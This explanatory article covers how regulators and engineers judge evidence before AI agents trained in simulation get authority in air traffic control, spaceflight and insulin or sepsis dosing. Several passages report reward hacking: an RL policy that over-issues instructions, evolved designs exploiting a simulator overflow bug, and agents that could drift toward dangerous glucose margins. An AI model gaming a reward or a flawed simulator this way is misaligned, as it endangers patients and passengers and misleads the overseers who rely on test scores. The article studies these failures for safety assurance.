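# Granting operational authority to AI agents trained in simulation: what counts as validated competence in aviation, space and medicine

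## What it means to give a trained agent operational authority

An AI agent is a software system that observes a situation and chooses actions. Engineers write some agents' behaviour by hand, while other agents learn theirs by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where mistakes do no real harm. Operational authority is permission for an agent's decisions to take effect in the real setting, with or without a person approving each one. That permission is hard to justify in aviation, spaceflight and medicine, because a wrong decision can kill people or lose a spacecraft, and because most of the evidence about a newly trained agent comes from the kind of simulator it was trained in.

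### From advising to acting alone

In air traffic control, for example, a controller watches the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and gives pilots instructions, called clearances, to turn, climb or descend. The clearances must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the UK air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has trained agents in simulation to do part of this work. A case study of the project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a plausible first use, in which an agent follows live traffic in one sector and recommends clearances to a controller. The controller accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation, and only the controller speaks to the pilots. This trial is hypothetical. As of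 January 2026, no system in operation automated controllers' decisions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

If such a trial went well, NATS could widen the agent's authority without changing the agent. While the agent only advises, a bad clearance reaches an aircraft only if the controller agrees to it. The agent might next send clearances directly to aircraft over a data link while the controller watched. The controller would then have to notice a bad clearance and countermand it in time. Later the agent might run the sector on a quiet night with nobody at the screen, and a bad clearance would go straight to the pilot.

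The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by this division of labour between system and person. The levels below come from *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), and the last column applies them to the air traffic agent.

| Level | What the system does | The air traffic agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Compiles traffic statistics |
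| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decision-making | Recommends clearances; the controller decides and issues them |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Transmits clearances; the controller supervises and can override |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | Runs the sector, with a remote monitor or with nobody |

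The 2024 edition of EASA's Concept Paper, its guidance on machine learning, makes finer distinctions. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable. Level 3 is split into 3A, where a person still safeguards the system from a distance, and 3B, where nobody supervises it. By these definitions, the advisory trial belongs at Level 1, although the case study places it on the border with Level 2.

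There is some reason for the case study's placement, because a level describes formal authority and an adviser can have considerable influence without it. Human-factors research has found that people who move from controlling a process to monitoring it gradually lose their grasp of the situation. A controller who has seen a long run of good recommendations may approve the next one without checking it, in effect letting the agent decide. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

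### How a policy is trained

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In the Bluebird agent, the policy is a small neural network, a mathematical function with a few thousand adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which each action receives a numerical reward and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple RL set-up.

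The simulator advances in steps of six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK. In the basic exercise, two Boeing 757s cross an invented sector at 30,000 feet. At each step the network receives four numbers per aircraft: the turn needed to face the next waypoint, the turn needed to face the one after it, the distance from the centreline of the route, and the time since the last instruction. It then picks one of five actions: turning either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or doing nothing. The simulator moves the aircraft and returns a reward. An episode lasts 300 steps, or thirty minutes of simulated flight.

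Most of the reward consists of penalties. For an aircraft d nautical miles off its centreline, the first term is exp(−(d/6)²) − 1, which is about −0.03 at one mile, −0.63 at six and −0.94 at ten, the edge of the airway. A second term penalises an instruction given within a minute of the previous one. If the exercise includes collision avoidance, a third term penalises headings that would bring aircraft within about 5 nautical miles of each other. At the end of the episode, the agent can earn a bonus for leaving the sector correctly, staying inside its bounds and using fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

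The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. It is 0.99 here, so a reward ten minutes ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its value. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this sum from any given situation. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they lead to better results than the critic predicted, and less likely if they lead to worse ones. The method used, Proximal Policy Optimisation, also limits the size of each adjustment to keep learning stable. Carvell and colleagues ran this cycle for 2 million steps to teach navigation and another 30 million to add collision avoidance, a total of about six years of simulated traffic.

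Nobody could gather this experience with real aircraft, because an untrained policy makes constant errors and real traffic cannot be sped up. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bluebird simulator, which has a faster-than-real-time mode built for training and evaluating agents. A digital twin is a simulator calibrated to match a particular real system.

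When training ends, the developers freeze the policy by fixing the network's parameters, so that nothing that happens in service changes them. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a frozen network is also typically deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same action. Freezing matters because test results describe the version that was tested. If the policy kept learning in service, earlier results would no longer describe the agent in use. However, freezing does not make it easier to predict what the policy will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

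### Why a good training score is not evidence of safety

A score measures success at what the designers specified. Carvell and colleagues trained one version of their policy without the penalty for frequent instructions. It learned to follow the routes by issuing a mean of 113 instructions per episode, roughly one every sixteen seconds, swinging the aircraft left and right around the centreline. With the penalty, the mean fell to 14.5. A software wrapper that merges a burst of small turns into one command ("turn right 70 degrees" in place of seven turns of 10) reduced it to 7.2. This flaw was easy to see and fix. But a reward that gives too little weight to some rare emergency would produce an agent that is consistently wrong in that emergency, and its average score would barely change.

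The choice of test scenarios also limits what the score can show. In this experiment, the test episodes came from the same random generator as the training episodes, with the same sector and type of aircraft. A high score shows that the policy can handle new episodes similar to those it trained on. It is weak evidence that the policy can handle a busy sector with mixed traffic, and even weaker evidence that it can handle live data. In simulation the network receives complete and exact inputs, while real radar and flight-plan feeds can be noisy, late or missing. The difference between how an agent behaves in the simulator and in the real setting is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

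Even a test record without a single dangerous event can mislead. Controllers learn to *ensure* separation, meaning that the aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction came. When instructors examined two other Bluebird agents in the tests that Carvell, Thomas and colleagues ran, neither agent let two aircraft come too close, and the assessor still graded both unsatisfactory on safety. (One agent followed hand-written rules and the other searched for optimal routes. The case study presents its RL agent as having passed the same examination, but the published results cover only those two.)

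### Verification, validation and the conditions of use

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system is built as specified, from validation, which establishes that it is fit for its real use. A training score does not separate the two. If the specification had required only that aircraft stay near the centreline and leave at the right point, the policy that issued 113 instructions might have passed verification. It would have failed validation, because no radio frequency or pilot could handle that many instructions.

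Both checks are harder for a trained policy than for ordinary software. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. No part of a neural network corresponds in this way to a requirement such as "keep aircraft 5 miles apart", so the engineer has to examine the network's behaviour and the data and training that shaped it. Hobbs and colleagues judge mathematical proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, because such proofs remain limited to small problems and short time spans. They also criticise the common practice of testing spacecraft software on recorded data, which can confirm that the code runs but can't show how the agent's decisions change the situation it faces next. Testing those effects requires a closed loop, in which each action feeds back into the simulation.

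Neither check means much unless the conditions it covers are stated. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its developers offer evidence. The ODD for the published Bluebird navigation policy would have to be limited to one invented sector, two aircraft of the same type and a single altitude. Authority over a real sector would extend far beyond it. In EASA's scheme, the ODD determines which training data developers should collect and what they should monitor in service, so an omission affects every later step. For example, if developers don't list strong wind as a condition, nobody notices that the evidence does not cover it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, observes that EASA makes the ODD central but gives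 developers no further guidance on how to define one.

### How severity sets the standard of evidence

Safety engineers require stricter evidence for functions whose failure would cause more harm. Civil aviation grades failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. For large aeroplanes, the tolerable probability per flight hour is about one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one, and one in a billion for a catastrophic one.

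The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves one failure per billion flight hours for each. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far more than any test programme can fly.

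Engineers can estimate such figures for hardware by calculation. If two independent pumps each fail rarely, both will fail together very rarely. Design mistakes do not combine this way, because every copy contains them. Two identical frozen policies given the same misleading observation will make the same mistake, so a second copy gives no protection. For software, aviation therefore relies on assurance levels, which require more rigorous development as the consequences of an error grow. EASA extends this approach to machine learning, though its 2024 guidance kept learned components out of the most critical functions and left RL to a later edition, which EASA (2026) released in June as a draft for comment. The draft covers both RL and Level 3.

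The evidence needed to justify using an AI system depends on how much people rely on its output, as well as on how severe a failure would be. EASA suggests that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool whose output people rely on unchecked needs qualification in proportion to the risk. By the same logic, the evidence needed to justify using the air traffic agent would grow at every step from Level 1 to Level 3, even if its network stayed the same.

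### Four kinds of evidence, and the trust gap

Four kinds of evidence could support a grant of authority. Test results show how often a fixed version of the agent succeeded in the situations the testers tried. Evidence about the development process, which EASA calls learning assurance, shows that the developers looked for errors in the data, the training and the finished model, and corrected those they found. Examination against human standards shows whether qualified assessors think the agent performs well enough for a person in the same job. Runtime assurance, which enforces limits during operation, provides evidence that certain dangerous actions will not take effect even if the policy selects them, provided that the separate enforcement mechanism works.

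Some of this evidence can only come from the real setting, but operators do not trust systems that have had too little testing, so they give them little further testing. Hobbs and colleagues call this circular problem the "trust gap". Simulation helps only in part, because realistic tests are scarce. Before it flew, the satellite controller in their study went through thousands of runs in a simple simulation, but only ten with the flight processor connected and eight with further flight hardware. The gap is wider still for RL in live air traffic control. The Bluebird case study finds no established regulatory route in the UK and no earlier trial to learn from, so it is difficult even to say what results should justify starting or stopping a trial.

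One way to begin is with tasks where failure is survivable. Early experiments with learned controllers in orbit have mostly dealt with which way a satellite points, probably because this is easier to learn and safer to test than controlling where it goes. Enforced limits also help because they let operators test an agent close to the edge of safe behaviour, where the data are most informative.

The air traffic trial instead grants the agent a little authority in order to gather evidence for granting more. Its weakness is that the controller filters everything the agent proposes. No one sees how a rejected clearance would have affected live traffic, and the controller deserves some of the credit when traffic flows smoothly. A good record at Level 1 is therefore direct evidence of how the controller and agent perform together, but only indirect evidence of how the agent would perform alone.

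## When a simulator counts as evidence: simulated patients and medical dosing

Much of the evidence for giving an agent wider authority has to come from simulation. Engineers were assessing the reliability of simulations long before anyone trained agents in them, and medicine has an unusually clear example of a regulator relying on such an assessment. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer model of people with diabetes in place of the animal tests that would otherwise precede a human trial of an automatic insulin controller.

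### Context of use and model risk

A simulator that is trustworthy for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a flight model that reproduces level cruise well may be badly wrong about a stall. Engineers therefore start by defining the context of use, which is the specific question they will use the simulation to answer and how much a decision depends on that answer.

V&V 40, the 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for models of medical devices, calls for stronger evidence of a model's credibility when the model risk is higher. Model risk combines the model's influence on a decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new insulin controller is safe enough for a first trial in adults. It might use simulated patients to estimate how often glucose would fall dangerously low overnight, and bench tests to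 show that the pump delivers the right dose. It would then rate the model risk of using the simulated patients for this decision. The company would need much stronger evidence that the same simulated patients are credible if it wanted to skip the trial and start selling the device.

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), follows the same logic. It responds to a problem the agency found in submissions, which "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible" (quoted in Lenz 2022, a commentary on the draft). Mezher (2022) notes in *Computational modeling and simulation* that the draft's nine steps rely heavily on V&V 40. In outline, the developer states the question, the context of use and the model risk, lists the evidence, sets the pass marks, and only then runs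 the comparisons. Setting the pass marks first stops the developer from choosing whichever comparison looks good.

Spacecraft engineers use a similar scheme. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current revision of NASA-STD-7009, has roots in the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It grades a model's influence on a decision from 1 (negligible), when engineers have ample flight or test data from the real system in its real environment, to 5 (controlling), when they have only the model. If they also have a credible second model, but no data from the real system or a similar one, the grade is still 4. By this measure, a simulator has controlling influence on the decision to deploy an agent trained and tested only in that simulator.

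### From correct code to a valid model

Once the developers know how much depends on the model, they check that the program solves its equations correctly. Code verification uses ordinary software methods, such as testing each unit separately and repeating old tests after every change. Solution verification is the check for numerical error. For instance, a program that simulates glucose in five-minute steps may miss a rapid fall, so a developer can halve the step and see whether the simulated glucose values change.

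Correct code can still solve the wrong equations, so validation compares the model's output with measurements, ideally ones that were not used to set the model's parameters. NASA grades this evidence on a scale from 0 to 4, and separately grades how closely the proposed use matches earlier uses. The table paraphrases both scales.

| Level | Comparison with reality | Match with intended use |
|---|---|---|
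| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its operating environment, over the full range and for every output | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Agrees with the real system in a representative environment, over much of the range and for all important outputs | Within the range covered by verification, with minor differences from earlier uses |
| 2 | Agrees with a representative system for at least some important outputs | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
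| 1 | Sound concept and specification, without the measured agreement that level 2 needs | Suitable type of model, but a first use or a major departure |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

No model matches measurements exactly, so agreement needs a definition. NASA's standard requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty intervals around the predicted and measured means. If a model predicts a lowest glucose of 80 ± 10 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) and patients reach 65 ± 8, the intervals overlap between 70 and 73, and the comparison could just pass. This test is weak by itself because a less precise model has wider intervals and passes more easily, so the standard also requires developers to define what they will count as a favourable comparison.

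Each successful comparison between the model and real data is a validation point, and the region that encloses these points is the domain of validation. A model that has been shown to match real glucose only after breakfasts of 50 to 75 grams of carbohydrate has no validation point for a 150-gram dinner after exercise. If the real system will have to handle such dinners, the developers are extrapolating.

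They also have to estimate how uncertain the output is. Some uncertainty is chance variation, such as the size of the next meal, and some is ignorance, such as a poorly measured response to insulin. A common method is Monte Carlo sampling, which involves drawing the uncertain quantities at random, running the model, and repeating this thousands of times to see how widely the results vary. Sensitivity analysis then shows which quantities affect the result most. NASA advises against combining the grades into a single score, which is sensible because flawless code doesn't make up for failing to compare the model with reality.

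None of this establishes how to judge a trained network. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the agency's guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms but not standalone machine learning. It can therefore apply to a simulated patient but not to a network that learned to treat that patient. NASA (2025) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

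### Training searches out the simulator's errors

The methods above work best when the simulator's errors are unrelated to the design under test. An engineer who designs a controller by hand reasons from physiology and uses the simulator to check the result. A small error in the simulator makes that check slightly wrong, and the error may go in either direction. A training algorithm, by contrast, tries millions of variations and keeps whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

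Suppose 1,000 candidate policies are equally good in reality, but the simulator misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The expected error for a single policy chosen in advance is zero. But the highest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the policy that scores highest will look about 6.5 points better than it is, on average. Reinforcement learning does not compare independent candidates like this, so its bias could be smaller or larger, but it would also be upward.

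Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected extreme cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a researcher used simulated evolution to design a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. The program found that a large enough force overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero. The simulator therefore scored these landings as perfectly gentle, although the real force would have been disastrous. That bug was easy to recognise once someone looked, but a simulated patient whose glucose falls a little too slowly would mislead training in the same way and be harder to notice.

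A model can predict glucose well and still be wrong about the effect of insulin. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* compares two neural networks that forecast the glucose of people with diabetes about equally well. One had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose, most likely because patients take insulin with meals and the network merged the two effects. This error did little harm when the network was used only for forecasting. The researchers then connected each network to a simple dosing rule that tries several doses and picks the one whose predicted glucose is closest to the target. Because the mistaken network predicts that insulin raises glucose, such a rule would tend to withhold insulin from a patient whose glucose is too high. Forecast accuracy was therefore adequate evidence for using the network to forecast, but nearly worthless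 as evidence for using it to choose doses.

Training can also lead the agent into conditions where the simulator was never validated. Simulated patients are built from measurements of people who received ordinary treatment. A learning agent may settle on an unusual pattern of large doses and long pauses, and nobody has data on how a real body would respond to it. Developers can check for this after training by recording the doses and glucose levels that the finished policy produces and comparing them with the validation points. If most of them fall outside the range of those points, the simulator's earlier validation does not apply to the policy.

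Testing the policy in the simulator that trained it cannot expose these faults, because the test and the training share the same errors. Testing it on new virtual patients can show whether it has memorised the peculiarities of its training patients, but the new patients obey the same equations. A more independent test would use a second simulator, with different equations and source data, that the developers never consult during training. The teams that built the two simulators may still have copied the same mistake from the same literature. If the developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, the second simulator in effect becomes part of the training.

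### Simulated patients with type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms the body over years, while too much can cause low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to unconsciousness within hours. An "artificial pancreas" combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. The system is a closed loop because each dose changes the glucose that the sensor measures next.

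Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built a simulator to test such controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Older diabetes simulators mostly predicted population averages, which don't show when an ordinary dose is too much for a particular patient. In this simulator, each patient has a separate set of 26 parameters, and the adults' insulin needs range from about 21 to 98 units a day. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delays of two insulin pumps.

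The core of the simulator is a set of equations for the movement of glucose and insulin through the body. For glucose in the blood, Gp, the main equation is:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

EGP is the glucose that the liver releases and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. Uii is the steady consumption of the brain and red blood cells, and E is the loss through the kidneys. The last two terms describe exchange with other tissues, such as muscle, which hold an amount Gt. Uptake in those tissues depends on insulin:

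Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

Here X is the delayed action of insulin, and Vm0, Vmx and Km0 are constants that differ between patients. The fraction on the right levels off as Gt grows, so doubling the glucose in the tissue less than doubles the uptake.

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the virtual patients against real data: measurements of how strongly patients respond to a corrective dose, glucose traces from children in a clinical study, and glucose traces from adults in whom doctors had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. The FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials. In April it allowed a human trial of a closed-loop controller based solely on simulated tests.

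The argument for this substitution is that a small group of animals would show little of the variation between human patients, while a simulator can test 300 virtual patients in extreme situations in a fraction of the time. The model had a very large influence on the decision, but the decision only permitted a clinical trial. Kovatchev and colleagues state that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

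The first trials went well. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) compared closed-loop control with patients' usual open-loop treatment in the clinic. With closed-loop control, night-time hypoglycaemic episodes fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night within the target range rose from 64 to 78 per cent. These results justified the decision to hold a trial, but they are weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, because a good controller can succeed despite a mediocre model.

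### What the virtual patients lacked

In later trials, patients under closed-loop control had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The simulator therefore underestimated the danger that an insulin controller most needs to avoid.

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe a likely cause. The 2008 equations left out the fact that insulin becomes more effective below a certain glucose level. The 2013 version multiplies the insulin term Vmx·X by (1 + r₁·risk). The risk is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal level, grows as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60 mg/dl. With this change, a slight overdose lowers the simulated patient's glucose further. The new version also includes glucagon,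 a hormone that counters the fall by making the liver release glucose. The team tested the new insulin term on data from experiments in which researchers lowered the glucose of 32 patients under controlled conditions.

The origin of the virtual patients was another weakness. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the underlying model came from measurements on 204 healthy people. When the simulator first came out, the developers had no reliable parameter distributions for people with diabetes, so they kept the variation between healthy adults and shifted averages such as the liver's glucose output. They made further changes to produce adolescents and children, which left the virtual children of 2008 two steps removed from the people they had measured.

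The FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for a single meal only. Users could simulate a whole day, but Dalla Man and colleagues warn that the results would not be realistic, because the patients' parameters never changed. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a review, notes that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In real patients, insulin sensitivity varies over the day, and glucose often rises before dawn. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* describes a later version that added both effects and extended the simulator's domain of validity to one day. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* finds that published simulators also lack a realistic account of patients' habits, such as when and how much they eat.

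These gaps matter more for an agent trained in the simulator than for a controller only tested there. Suppose the agent is rewarded for time spent in a glucose range whose lower edge borders on hypoglycaemia. If the simulator produces too few episodes of low glucose, the agent can earn more reward by holding glucose close to that edge, with almost no penalty. A human designer who chose a cautious margin for clinical reasons would not drift towards that edge.

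Researchers nevertheless often train and test controllers in the same family of models. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, a 2026 study of a reinforcement-learning controller, used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children from Simglucose, an open-source program that reimplements the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The study cites the FDA's approval of the UVA/Padova simulator as a sign of its clinical relevance, but the FDA approved it to replace animal tests, and training a policy is a different context of use. Results like these can help researchers decide which controllers to study further, but they are poor evidence that any of those controllers is safe.

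In *replay* simulation, a newer method, researchers fit a model to one patient's recorded glucose, meals and insulin, then estimate what would have happened under another controller. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* tests this on a randomised crossover trial in which each patient had used two kinds of automatic control. The researchers built 64 virtual subjects, each from one patient's data under one kind of control, and simulated each under the other kind. They compared the predictions with what actually happened and report that the method reproduced the trial. This is a demanding check because the model has to predict the effect of changing the controller, which is also what a developer of a new policy needs to know.

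### A neural network takes over the dosing

In 2023 Boris Kovatchev's group at UVA tested a neural network that controlled insulin dosing in people. The group trained the network to imitate an existing controller that uses model-predictive control (MPC), rather than training it by reinforcement learning. At each step, an MPC controller uses equations of the patient's metabolism to forecast glucose under many possible sequences of doses, selects the best sequence and delivers only its first dose. This takes more computing than a small pump can easily provide. A network can learn to map the same inputs almost directly to the chosen dose.

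*MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a related approach in simulation. During training, the MPC "teacher" received the simulated patient's complete internal state, including quantities that no sensor can measure. The network received only measurements and learned to reproduce the teacher's doses. This avoids error-prone estimates of the hidden state in service, but the teacher's advantage depends on the simulator modelling that state correctly.

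In the UVA crossover trial, 15 adults used both controllers, in random order, during two consecutive 20-hour sessions in a hotel. They followed their usual routines as closely as they could, and everyone involved knew which controller was in use.

| | Neural network | Original MPC controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Glucose variability (coefficient of variation) | 29.3% | 29.1% |

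No serious adverse events occurred with either controller, and the network needed about a sixth as much computation as the other controller. When given identical inputs, the controllers recommended doses that differed on average by 0.031 units of insulin per hour. The virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator need about 47 units a day, or 2 an hour, so the difference is less than 2 per cent of a typical dose. UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) still calls for more research before patients use the system.

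Imitation makes the safety argument much easier. The network was trained to match the MPC controller's dose, so it was not rewarded for exploiting errors in a simulated patient. Its developers could rely on the evidence for the original controller and only had to show that the copy was close enough. The trial supports that claim for ordinary conditions. It provides little evidence about rare ones, since 15 people for 20 hours amounts to 300 hours with each controller, and an average difference can hide an occasional large one. The trial also does not show that a policy that discovered its own dosing strategy would be safe, because this network was trained to copy an existing one.

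A second trial tested a smaller neural network outside the hotel. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) followed six adults for a week of usual care and a week with AIDANET, a system that can work without the user announcing meals. Time in range was 63.3 per cent under usual care and 66.4 per cent with AIDANET, while time below 70 mg/dl was 0.9 per cent under usual care and 1.6 per cent with AIDANET. No serious adverse events occurred. Six participants are too few to conclude much from either difference, and the paper recommends larger trials.

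The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the network copy took up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99 per cent of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and there was no deviation when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. The last result is the most reassuring, because extra insulin is most dangerous when glucose is low. But a controller that issues a command every five minutes issues 288 a day, so about three a day would differ by more than 0.0317 units, and a safety assessor would want to know how large those differences were.

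A larger follow-up trial with 40 adults is planned to finish in July 2026, according to a listing on Tundra Space. It compares AIDANET's fully automatic mode with modes in which the user helps. UVA hopes that future networks will learn from each wearer's data. Such a network would no longer be a fixed copy of a tested controller, so each change would need its own justification.

### Sepsis and the problem of learning from records

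Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The right balance between them is uncertain and changes by the hour. Sepsis has no counterpart to the UVA/Padova simulator, although choosing these doses seems a natural task for reinforcement learning. Patients differ in their infections, organs and earlier illnesses, and no trusted set of equations connects a dose with survival weeks later.

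Researchers therefore turn to hospital records, which cover only patients treated under the doctors' policy. Estimating from these records how patients would have fared under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who look alike in the records, doctors gave 20 a high dose of a drug, and 14 survived. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 49 survived, so the overall survival rate was 63 per cent. A new policy would give everyone the high dose. Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the dose that patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The weight is 1 / 0.2 = 5 for high-dose patients and zero for low-dose patients. The new policy's estimated survival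 rate is therefore (14 × 5) / 100, or 70 per cent, which appears to be 7 percentage points better than the doctors' rate.

Now suppose half of the patients were frail. The doctors could see this at the bedside and never gave a frail patient the high dose, but nobody recorded which patients were frail.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 14 of 20 survived (70%) | 24 of 30 survived (80%) |
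| Frail patients | None treated | 25 of 50 survived (50%) |
| What the records show | 14 of 20 survived (70%) | 49 of 80 survived (61%) |

Among robust patients, survival was 10 points lower on the high dose. If the high dose harms frail patients to the same extent, only 40 per cent of them would survive it, and the new policy's true survival rate would be 55 per cent. The estimate would then be 15 points too high, and the apparent improvement would be a loss of 8 points. This error is due to confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is, as when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients and the drug appears to cause their deaths.

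Sequences of decisions add a further problem because the weights multiply. A policy that makes a decision every four hours makes 18 over three days of treatment. If doctors agreed with it 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step, their decisions would match it throughout for only about 1 patient in 600 (0.7¹⁸). An estimate from a database of 17,000 patients would then rest on about 28 of them.

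The best-known attempt is the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018). They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one American database, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups, and divided treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The learning algorithm received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died. From 500 candidate models, the team chose the one with the highest conservative estimate of value, then evaluated it on a second database with 79,073 admissions. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and mortality was lowest among patients who had received doses close to its recommendations.

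That last pattern is suggestive but open to the problem in the example, because patients whose doctors follow a standard course may be those whose illness does too. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned an optimal strategy. In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's creators, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. They advised readers to ask whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients actually contributed to the estimate, and whether the policy would behave sensibly in new patients.

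Komorowski and colleagues replied with a fuller account of their method. In 2022, Festor and colleagues, working with members of the original team, gave a more substantial answer. They defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made an unsafe choice in each. The AI Clinician made unsafe choices less often than doctors in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then changed the reward to penalise such choices, and the retrained version was safer still. This is useful evidence about recognisable blunders, but whether patients would live longer remains an open question because that estimate still depends on the records.

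Later research has focused on narrower decisions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. It recommended vasopressin for more patients than doctors did, and recommended starting it earlier, when patients were on lower doses of the first vasopressor. Mortality was lower where doctors had acted in line with the recommendation. Limiting the policy to a single decision greatly reduces the problem of multiplying weights, and the team tested the policy on patients from other hospitals. But this study was also retrospective. A randomised trial would remove the confounding, because chance, rather than a doctor's judgement, would determine which patients were treated under the policy.

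### What the FDA asks of devices that adjust treatment

The sepsis policies only recommend doses, so a doctor can refuse a strange one. An insulin controller changes the dose itself every few minutes, often while the patient is asleep. In 2023 the FDA published separate guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, on equipment that, like an insulin controller, measures some condition of the body and automatically adjusts treatment in response.

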